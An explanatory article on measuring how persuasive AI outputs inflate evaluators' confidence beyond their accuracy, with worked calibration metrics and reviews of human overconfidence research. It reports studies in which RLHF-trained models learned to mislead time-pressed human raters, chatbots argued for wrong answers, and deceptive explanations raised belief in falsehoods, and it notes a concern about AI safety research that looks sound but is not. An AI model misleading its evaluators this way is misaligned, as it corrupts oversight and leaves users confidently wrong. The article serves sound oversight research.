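# Evaluator false confidence as a measure of harm from persuasive AI outputs

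## Approval, accuracy and confidence: three ways to judge the effect of an AI output

Evaluator false confidence is the amount by which people's confidence in their judgements of AI outputs exceeds how often those judgements are right. It is one possible measure of the harm that persuasive AI outputs do. More familiar measures record whether people liked an answer or whether the answer was correct. Evaluator false confidence is used to measure whether reading the answer made people better or worse at estimating how likely they are to be right. The idea draws on older research into overconfidence, advice taking and automation, and on the newer problem of overseeing AI systems whose work is hard for people to check.

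The measures can give different results, as an example from 2024 shows. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes at a time to check a language model's answers to questions about long passages. One passage was a science-fiction story in which beings called Belphins govern the Earth, and the question was whether the Belphins are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but two versions of the same model, from before and after training on human ratings, both chose "alien race" and quoted the story in support. Evaluators rejected the earlier version's argument because the lines it quoted had no bearing on whether the Belphins were robots. The later version wrote that the Belphins come from another solar system, breathe a different air and have a different physiology. Evaluators commented that this argument "provides the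 evidence needed".

The evaluators stated their confidence only after reading an argument, so nobody knows how sure they would have been without it. Suppose one of them had skimmed the story, leaned towards the wrong answer, "alien race", with 55% confidence, and become 90% confident after reading the better argument. Counting approvals would record a success for the later version of the model and a failure for the earlier one. Counting the model's errors would record one error for each version, whether or not the evaluator was fooled. Measuring the evaluator's confidence would show the change from hesitantly wrong to firmly wrong. In a programming case from the same study, where the confidence figure is real, an evaluator wrote four tests for a program, saw it pass all four and declared it correct with 100% confidence. The program failed nearly three quarters of the tests in the full set.

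### Evaluators, ratings and calibration

An evaluator is anyone who judges whether an AI output is correct or good, such as a paid rater, an expert reviewer, or a user deciding whether to believe a chatbot. Approval is the evaluator's judgement that an output is correct, or better than another, whether or not it is. Confidence is the probability the evaluator assigns to an output, or their own judgement, being correct.

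A person is well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of the judgements they hold at 80% confidence are correct. An evaluator whose confidence averages 80% but who is right 60% of the time has 20 points of false confidence. A single mistake is not enough to establish false confidence, because a perfectly calibrated person is still wrong on one in ten judgements held at 90%. The reader of the Belphin story made a confident error, but many more of that reader's judgements would be needed to tell whether it was bad luck or a habit.

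People can have false confidence even when AI improves their work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

Evaluators' judgements affect both users and models. A user who asks a chatbot about a rash or a contract has to evaluate the answer, and then acts on that judgement. Models are affected through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the second model. Developers want correct answers, but the training rewards answers that hurried raters are predicted to approve of, and Wen and colleagues note that such raters tend to let through flawed answers that are assertive, flattering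 or long. Developers then often use more human ratings to check whether the training worked, so the same weakness can affect both the training and the check.

The stakes are higher when the evaluators are safety researchers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe, and people review it. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the next system is not covertly pursuing its own goals, and this estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. The paper warns that the research could look compelling but contain the kinds of errors that reviewers miss, leading developers to release a dangerous system they believe is safe. This could happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

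### Five premises

The case for measuring evaluators' calibration directly rests on five premises:

1. Persuasive outputs can raise evaluators' confidence by more than they raise evaluators' accuracy.
2. Approval cannot reveal when this has happened.
3. The accuracy of the model cannot reveal it either.
4. False confidence is a harm, or a close cause of harm.
5. Researchers can measure it well enough for the measurement to be useful.

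In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that confidence can rise without a gain in accuracy. In their first experiment, students answered two-choice reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. On the last question, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer, whether or not it was correct. Average confidence on that question rose from 21 to 76 on a slider from 0 to 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so the slider value is not a probability of being right. If 0 stands for a coin toss and 100 for certainty, the students went from about 60% sure to about 88% sure.

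Some of that rise is probably an artefact. The experimenters had picked the questions on which each student was least sure, and simply asking again would tend to produce a higher number. That alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 55 points, but the choice of question clearly matters. In a later experiment, where people started at 90 on the slider, conversations with human or AI advisers lowered confidence to 78 and raised accuracy from 50% to 61%, so such conversations can raise confidence but don't always do so.

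Other studies find smaller gaps of the same kind. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged factual claims with advice in eight rhetorical styles. Overall accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, but confidence rose under every style, including a Socratic one that did not improve accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%).

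Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, produced a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy by choosing film questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. When people had access to the AI, their confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 and their correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. This design isolates the effect well but provides little evidence of how often it occurs, and the researchers grant that following AI advice is usually rational.

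It is less clear that persuasiveness itself is responsible. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, compared neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of the same predictions. Style had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of people's decisions, though explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The more serious objection to the premise is that people adjust when they promptly learn who was right. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, which gave such feedback, the chatbot persuaded 95% of students after four correct answers and 61% after four wrong ones. In a second experiment without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

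Approval cannot expose an evaluator's false confidence because it is the evaluator's own verdict. A reader who has accepted a bad argument approves of it for the same reason that they are now sure of it. Preference is no better a guide, since the style of advice that Sabouri and colleagues' participants ranked first gave no reliable gain in accuracy. A defender of approval can answer that its quality varies and that the best approval does track correctness, since the answer key in which the Belphins are robots is itself the verdict of three to five readers with no time limit.

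Accuracy is a property of the output, and two outputs with the same error can affect a reader very differently. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that people believed false news headlines more when an AI system labelled them as true, and more still when it added an explanation to the same wrong label. But Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a person who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will mostly be right. There should therefore be less false confidence to find as models improve, though at 95% accuracy such a person is still wrong one time in twenty and can't tell which answers are the wrong ones.

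The usual reason for counting a mistaken degree of belief as a harm, even before anyone acts on it, is that doubt is useful. People who are unsure can look the matter up, ask a colleague or decline to answer, but they have no reason to do so once they feel sure. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people working alone declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult an AI whose advice was always wrong. However, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which people's final decisions were more accurate when an AI was presented as more confident than it should have been, so distorting confidence can sometimes help.

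Measuring false confidence requires honest probabilities from the evaluators, many judgements, and correct answers to compare them with. Getting honest probabilities takes care. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators in a way that deliberately discouraged the answer "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the resulting percentages as true probabilities. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use judges' probabilities for a rival measure, which is how much more judges believe an AI when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. Correct answers are the hardest to obtain, because the tasks that matter most, as Bowkis and colleagues argue for safety research, lack clear criteria of success, and human judges err systematically on them.

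### Deception, persuasion and a model's own overconfidence

Deception requires the speaker to have an aim to mislead, or at least something that functions as one, but even an honest mistake in fluent prose can produce false confidence in the listener. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training on human ratings makes language models indifferent to truth. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's contrast between the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and the bullshitter, who does not care what it is. Indifference to truth may not describe every current model, but a reader who believes a false claim is equally wrong whether it came from a liar or a bullshitter.

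Readers also have trouble telling whether an AI is mistaken or deliberately misleading them. In a study by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot followed instructions to argue for wrong answers. Students who had used it rated how likely it was that the chatbot had been mistaken, and how likely it was that it had been instructed to mislead. The average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9, respectively, on a seven-point scale. A practical advantage of measuring calibration is that it doesn't require first deciding which explanation is correct.

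Persuasion is different again, because it may lead people to the truth. Marusich and colleagues report that social scientists reserve the word for influence that is intentional, uses no coercion and works through symbols, typically language. Intention is awkward to ascribe to a language model, so it is simpler to call an output persuasive if its wording, arguments or manner change what people believe, whether or not its conclusion is true. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the chatbot had no track record when students answered the first question. On that question, it won over 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. If good arguments raise a person's confidence from 50% to 90%, and the person is right nine times in ten in such cases, the arguments have been very persuasive but have caused no false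 confidence.

A model's own overconfidence is a mismatch between the probabilities it assigns to its answers and how often they are right. DeVilling gives an example of how little we may learn about the user by measuring this mismatch. A model answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration, but it phrases every answer as a flat assertion. A user who takes the wording at face value is certain of all 50 answers, including the 15 that are wrong.

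Exposure to an AI's outputs can also improve people's judgment of them. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's confidence scores over many trials. In some conditions, the scores were systematically distorted or even inverted, so that high confidence went with low accuracy. With practice, participants in all conditions became better at judging when the AI was right.

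## How a change in calibration is scored

Scoring an evaluator's calibration requires two numbers for each output $i$: the probability $p_i$ the evaluator gave that the output was correct, and $y_i$, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The usual formulas combine these numbers over $n$ outputs, and several of them come from weather forecasting.

An invented example shows how the scores differ. An evaluator estimates the probability that each of a model's 100 answers is correct, and 60 of them are. Suppose the model could have written the same answers in three ways. In the plain version, the evaluator can partly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They give 80% to 60 answers, of which 48 are correct, and 30% to the other 40, of which 12 are correct. In the persuasive version, every answer sounds convincing, and the evaluator gives each one 90%. In the vague version,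 the answers are so noncommittal that the evaluator can't tell which are correct. They know the model is right about 60% of the time, so they give each answer 60%.

### False confidence and calibration error

False confidence concerns the evaluator's own judgements, so low probabilities have to be turned round. Someone who gives an answer 30% is 70% sure that it is wrong. Let $c_i$ be the larger of $p_i$ and $1-p_i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the evaluator's verdict on output $i$ is right and 0 if it is not. Then

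$$\text{false confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

With the plain version, the evaluator rightly approves 48 answers and rightly rejects 28, so 76 of the 100 verdicts are right. Their average confidence is also 76% (80% on 60 verdicts and 70% on 40), so their false confidence is zero. False confidence is 90 − 60 = 30 points with the persuasive version and 60 − 60 = 0 with the vague version.

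Turning the low probabilities round matters when people are too sure in both directions. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. At first the novices classified about 70% of the cells correctly, yet almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Their probabilities were too extreme at both ends of the scale, and these errors nearly cancelled out, so the average of their raw probabilities would have made them look far better calibrated than they were. The paper's term for this pattern is over-extremity. Over-prediction is the tendency to give probabilities that are too high along the whole scale, as people do with the persuasive version in the invented example.

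Even after this conversion, an average can hide errors that cancel out, as when someone is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy level by level. Perfect calibration, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, requires the two to match at every level. To estimate the departure from this ideal, a researcher sorts the judgements into $M$ bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin $m$, the researcher takes the average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and the share correct $\text{acc}_m$, and weights the gap between them by the number of judgements $n_m$ in the bin:

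$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

In the plain version, 48 of the 60 answers rated 80% are correct, as are 12 of the 40 rated 30%, so both gaps are zero and so is the ECE. The ECE is 0.30 for the persuasive version and zero for the vague one. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin.

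ECE is hard to estimate well from the few dozen judgements a human evaluator can make. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the binned estimate can be large even for a perfectly calibrated model. This happens because chance deviations in either direction count as error and never cancel. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten judgements at 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and luck alone will put their accuracy an average of nearly 10 points away from 80%. With 100 judgements, the average gap is still about 3 points.

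The score also depends on the choice of bins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a review which warns that this choice is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not. Human raters tend to favor round numbers, which often fall on the boundary between two bins. Hegeman and colleagues therefore computed their bin-based scores twice, with boundary ratings placed in the lower bin and then in the upper, and averaged the results. A better estimator can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of a standard form of calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

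### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier had a different worry, which was that forecasters would play the scoring system instead of saying what they thought. The score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed as a remedy is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

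A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the person was completely certain and always wrong. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain".

Honesty is the best policy under this score, and a line of algebra shows why. If an evaluator believes that an answer has probability $q$ of being correct but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

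$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The evaluator controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when $p = q$. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who puts down only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it, Brier wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself". ECE doesn't have this property. An evaluator who knows that 60% of the answers are correct can bring their ECE to zero by saying 60% every time, whatever they think of each answer, so a researcher who paid people for low ECE would be paying them to be vague. (Paying them by a proper rule has practical problems of its own.)

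In the plain version, the 48 correct answers rated 80% contribute 0.04 each and the 12 wrong ones contribute 0.64 each. The 12 correct answers rated 30% contribute 0.49 each and the 28 wrong ones contribute 0.09 each. The total is 18 over 100 answers, so the Brier score is 0.18. The persuasive version scores 0.33 and the vague version scores 0.24.

The logarithmic score is another proper rule. It uses the probability that the evaluator gave to whatever turned out to be true:

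$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Guo and colleagues describe the logarithmic score, which they call negative log likelihood, as a standard measure of a probabilistic model's quality. The three versions score 0.54, 0.98 and 0.67, which puts them in the same order as the Brier score does. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 2.3 to the total behind the logarithmic score, one given with 99% adds 4.6, and one given with 100% adds an infinite amount, whereas no single error can add more than 1 to the total behind the Brier score. One answer like that of Wen and colleagues' programming evaluator, who was 100% sure of a faulty program, would make the whole group's average infinite. The logarithmic score therefore suits human judgements only if the researcher caps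 the probabilities, at 99% for instance, and the result then depends heavily on the cap.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.33 is worse than one of 0.24, but the number alone does not reveal what went wrong. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Group the outputs by the probability that the evaluator gave them. Suppose that $n_k$ outputs received the probability $P_k$ and that a share $q_k$ of these were correct, while the share correct over all outputs was $\bar{y}$. Then

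$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(P_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(q_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination, and it is higher when answers that the evaluator rated differently also differed in how often they were correct. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of correct and wrong outputs, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three versions.

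Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive reading of the same terms. Reliability is how much the Brier score would improve if each of the evaluator's ratings were replaced with the share of answers at that rating that were correct. For the persuasive version, this correction changes every 90% to 60% and lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.24, so reliability is 0.09. Resolution is how much better the corrected ratings score than a single rating, equal to the overall share correct, given to every answer. For the plain version, that single rating scores 0.24 and the evaluator scores 0.18, so resolution is 0.06.

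Siegert's interpretation also applies to other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split into such terms. When a researcher puts ratings of 81%, 84% and 88% into one bin, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, but Siegert's differences still do.

| | Plain | Persuasive | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
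| False confidence | 0 | 30 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate at a 50% threshold | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean confidence on wrong outputs | 45% | 90% | 60% |
| Mean confidence on correct outputs | 70% | 90% | 60% |

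### Perfect calibration with no discrimination

The last column of the table shows a serious problem with measuring calibration alone. The reader of the vague version is perfectly calibrated but can no longer tell correct answers from wrong ones. If they approve every answer they think is more likely right than wrong, they approve all 40 wrong answers, while the reader of the plain version approved 12. A developer who trained a model to minimise evaluators' calibration error could succeed by making its answers uniformly uninformative. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. The most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%.

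The reader of the vague version at least knows how little they know, but whether that helps depends on the stakes. Hegeman and colleagues analyse decisions in which a person acts only if their probability passes a threshold, and the same method works here. Suppose that acting on a correct answer gains £25 and acting on a wrong one loses £75, so that acting makes sense only above 75%. The reader of the plain version acts on the 60 answers they rated 80% and gains £300. The reader of the vague version never acts, so they gain nothing. The reader of the persuasive version acts on all 100 answers and loses £1,500. If the gain and the loss are both £50, however, acting makes sense above 50%. The reader of the plain version then gains £1,800. The other two readers act on all 100 answers and gain £1,000 each, so the reader of the vague version, who is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the answers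 apart, does no better than the reader of the persuasive version.

The Brier score gets worse when either reliability or resolution does, but on its own it doesn't show which one changed. A fourth, emphatic version of the answers could lead its reader to sort them into the same two groups as the reader of the plain version, but to give 100% to the better group and 60% to the worse one. Its Brier score would be 0.24, the same as for the vague version. Resolution would still be 0.06 because the reader can tell the two groups apart, but being much too sure of both worsens reliability from 0 to 0.06. The vague version's reader can't tell the answers apart, but has confidence that correctly reflects this.

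Reliability and resolution together are therefore the best answer to the objection, with the Brier score as a check on both. Reliability squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is the same for a person who is 30 points too sure as for one who is 30 points too doubtful. A researcher studying persuasion also needs to report false confidence to show the direction of the error.

The two average confidences at the bottom of the table are a simpler measure because they need no bins. Average confidence in wrong answers is the closest measure of the harm, and it differs across all three versions. But a person could lower it by doubting everything, so it should always be reported with average confidence in correct answers. The gap between the two is 25 points in the plain version and zero in the others. Compared with the plain version, the persuasive version raised confidence in correct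 answers by 20 points and in wrong answers by 45. The false positive rate is less dependable because it changes with the threshold for approval. At a threshold of 70%, it would stay at 30% for the plain version and 100% for the persuasive version, but drop to zero for the vague version. The reader of the vague version would also reject all 60 correct answers.

It is tempting to conclude that lost discrimination is the worse of the two losses. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that forecasters can always correct poor reliability statistically but cannot recover resolution in the same way. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give an example that makes the point vividly. A person gets 60% of a set of questions right. They put 90% on every answer that is right and 80% on every answer that is wrong. Their average confidence is 86%, so they have 26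 points of false confidence. But anyone who learned the code could separate their right answers from their wrong ones without a single mistake. (Fleming and Lau say that more diverse ratings would improve the person's resolution further; by Murphy's formula it is already as high as it can be.)

This kind of correction requires a record of past judgements, the right answers, and someone to do the work. A company that employs raters may have all three, but a person who asks a chatbot about a rash has none of them and will act on the uncorrected 80%.

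Two evaluators can have the same calibration and resolution scores, yet which one is more useful can depend on the threshold for action. In an example from Hegeman and colleagues, one evaluator assigns a probability of 0% to a sixth of the items, 50% to two thirds and 100% to the remaining sixth. Another assigns about 21% to half of the items and about 79% to the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 1/12. The first makes better decisions if action is worthwhile above 25%, but the second does if the threshold is 50%.

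### Confidence in one's own verdicts

Resolution also depends on how hard the task is. An evaluator checking easy sums will separate right from wrong far better than one checking proofs, even if both are equally good at noticing when they are unsure. Psychologists who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, have tried to remove this effect with a measure called meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime").

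The score builds on d′, a measure from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each output gives the evaluator an impression of how good it is. Impressions of correct outputs form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong outputs form another. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When it is zero, the evaluator can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. For the plain version, whose reader approves 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, d′ is about 1.4.

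If the evaluator uses these impressions perfectly, they will be most confident when the impression is far from the line between approving and rejecting. So d′ also determines how well their confidence could separate their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Researchers estimate meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, as the d′ that an evaluator who used the impressions perfectly would have needed to produce those ratings. Fleming and Lau divide meta-d′ by d′ and call the ratio metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the evaluator's confidence reflects all the information behind their verdicts, and a ratio of 0.7 means that it reflects 70% of it. *Contested science* applies meta-d′ to people's readings of disputed evidence, where a negative value means that their confidence separated correct from incorrect readings worse than chance.

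Meta-d′ measures something narrower than resolution. A persuasive output could destroy an evaluator's ability to tell correct from wrong, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ might not show the loss, because it compares the evaluator's confidence only with whatever ability remains. A researcher also can't calculate the ratio for the persuasive and vague versions, where the evaluator gives the same verdict with the same confidence a hundred times. By design, meta-d′ excludes the general level of confidence, which is what false confidence measures.

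It also needs a lot of data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found faults in all of them. Many changed strongly with people's performance on the task, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people were retested. To check precision, Rahnev corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings. With 400 judgements, the measures fell on average by about one standard deviation of their normal fluctuation, but with 50 judgements they fell by only a third of one. A study in which each evaluator judges 20 or 30 outputs is therefore unlikely to detect a small change this way. One of the 17 measures, the difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers, was close in precision to the more elaborate ones.

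### What to compare with what

Attributing any of these scores to an AI output requires a comparison, because an evaluator with 20 points of false confidence may have had all 20 before reading the output. The harm done by an output is the change in the score, which researchers can measure in several ways.

A before-and-after comparison takes the same person's probabilities before and after they read an argument. It removes differences between people, since someone who is always too sure will be too sure both times. It does not remove the effects of practice, of a second look, or of simply being asked again, which probably explain part of the rise in confidence that Jones and colleagues recorded. A control group deals with these. If $S$ is any of the scores, the effect of the argument is

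$$(S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})_{\text{argument}} - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})_{\text{no argument}}$$

Hegeman and colleagues' blood cell experiment shows how much the subtraction can matter. Novices judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged a further set without help. The AI was right about 94% of the time, but different groups saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw the original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

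Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in every group, so without the other groups for comparison, a researcher might have credited the cautious AI with the gain. Calibration differed between groups, with reliability improving from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changing in the others. Resolution did not clearly improve more in that group than elsewhere. The novices had apparently learned to be less sure in general, without learning which cells called for doubt. The experiment tested them on new cells after taking the AI away, so it isolates what carried over to their unaided judgement, though only within a single session. Asking about the same answer before and after an argument instead isolates the argument's effect on that one judgement.

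Comparing an answer alone with the same answer plus an argument shows what the argument adds. The comparison is needed because an AI's answer is already evidence. If people know that a model is right 90% of the time, its answer should raise their confidence a good deal without any persuasion. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used this comparison and found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. Explanations can also improve calibration. In two experiments, *Knowing (not) to know* asked human experts to make predictions, let them hand each task to an AI, and varied whether they first received explanations of the AI's logic. The explanations brought the experts' confidence closer to their actual performance, and they handed over tasks more often as a result.

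This comparison does not separate an argument's evidence from its presentation. Evaluators may grow more confident after reading an argument because of a relevant fact, a confident tone or the length of the text. To isolate persuasiveness, a researcher has to compare two equally accurate outputs that differ only in presentation, as Marusich and colleagues did with their neutral and persuasive explanations.

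The two outputs must be equally accurate because of Murphy's uncertainty term. Suppose that a better model gets 90% of its answers right and an evaluator gives 90% to every one of them. The Brier score is 0.09, half that of the plain version in the example, although this evaluator can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Comparing an old model with a new one would then show a large improvement in the score with no improvement in the evaluator's judgement. People also tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, so the two outputs should be right and wrong on the same questions, not just equally often. They should also contain the same facts. The reader of the vague version in the example might have lost all discrimination because the model left out the evidence, which is a different fault from presenting it badly.

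A single experiment can combine these comparisons. Evaluators read a question and a proposed answer and state a probability that the answer is correct. The experimenter then randomly assigns each evaluator to state a probability again with no argument, after reading a plain argument for the answer, or after reading a persuasive argument that uses the same facts. The change in the no-argument group is the effect of being asked twice. Subtracting it from the change in the plain group leaves the effect of the argument, and the difference between the changes in the plain and persuasive groups is the effect of the wording.

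## Overconfidence and advice taking among people

Decades before chatbots, psychologists found that people's confidence can rise while their accuracy stays the same. They gave people more to read, someone to talk to or an adviser to consult, then measured their confidence and accuracy. Much of this work supports the premise that persuasive outputs can raise confidence more than accuracy. Some of it also shows that researchers can easily mistake the effect of hard questions for overconfidence in the people answering them.

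### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is believing that you did better than you did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right thinks they got five. Overplacement is wrongly believing that you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when researchers ask people for ranges that have a 90% chance of containing quantities such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half of the time.

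An evaluator's false confidence is both overestimation and overprecision, because evaluators rate their judgements one at a time and the two errors can't be separated in that format. Moore and Healy give the example of a question about whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure they answered correctly overestimates their performance on the question and is also too sure of what they know about absinthe, which is overprecision. The errors can be separated when people estimate a total. An evaluator who checked 20 answers and got 15 right might guess 12 and be far too sure of that guess, which is overprecision without overestimation.

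Overplacement is different, because an evaluator could be 20 points too sure of their verdicts and still think other evaluators do better. People often rate themselves below others when a task is hard. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on native Amazon plants at only 6% on average.

### Why people become surer

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment that resembles the situation of an evaluator reading a longer and longer argument. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read a case study of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, confidence was 33% at first and accuracy was 26%. By the end, confidence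 had risen to 53%, while accuracy was 28%. Blind guessing would score 20%. More than 90% of the readers were overconfident by the end.

Nobody was trying to persuade these readers of anything, and the material was genuine. Some of the rise in confidence may come from answering the same questions four times, and a single case study is a narrow base for a general claim. Still, almost all scholars of clinical judgement recommend that clinicians temper their confidence, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015).

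Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky thought evidence can do this because people respond to its strength, meaning how clearly it points one way, and neglect how much trust it deserves. Someone reading a letter of recommendation notices how warm it is and gives too little thought to whether the writer is credible. Tversky (1990) reports in *Decision Under Conflict* that the pair tested this idea on 16 Stanford students. The students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They then saw records of heads and tails and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads.

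The right answer follows from Bayes' rule. The odds start out even. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

$$\text{odds in favour of heads} = 1.5^{\,h-t}$$

The correct probability depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Five heads and no tails, 11 heads and 6 tails, and 19 heads and 14 tails all give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. But the students' median answer was 92.5% for the first record, 64.5% for the second and 60% for the third.

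Another of the experiments more closely resembles the effect of a one-sided argument. Fifty students considered a record of 10 heads in 12 spins and judged whether the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the only other possible type landed heads 50% of the time, the right answer was 80% and the median answer was 85%. When the other type landed heads 25% of the time, the right answer was 99.9%, but the median rose only to 90%. The students had mostly considered how well ten heads fit the type they were asked about, and had paid little attention to how well it fit the alternative. An evaluator can make the same mistake with prose. For example, the later model's point that the Belphins come from another solar system fits a race of robots about as well as it fits a race of aliens.

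These effects are probably smaller than the original figures suggest. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, rolled real dice in front of 111 people and inferred their beliefs from the bets they placed for money. A small amount of clear-cut evidence still moved people more than a large amount of mixed evidence that was equally informative. But the average gap, adjusted for risk aversion, was about 6 percentage points, compared with about 21 in Griffin and Tversky's data. People underreacted to both kinds of evidence, but less to the clear-cut kind. A striking argument may therefore make people more confident than equally informative mixed evidence would, without making them overconfident.

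People also partly persuade themselves. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff proposed in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that after choosing an answer, people look for evidence that supports it and disregard evidence against it. When participants wrote down reasons, only writing reasons against their chosen answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

Conversation seems to strengthen this habit. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) had people discuss a decision with others and then make the final choice alone. When people predicted sports results, discussion raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy, calibration or resolution. Even people who met unanimous disagreement often failed to change their choice or lower their confidence. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that discussion raises confidence mainly because it makes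 people explain their choices, a process they call rationale construction. In what they describe as a preliminary test, confidence also rose when people built a case for their position alone.

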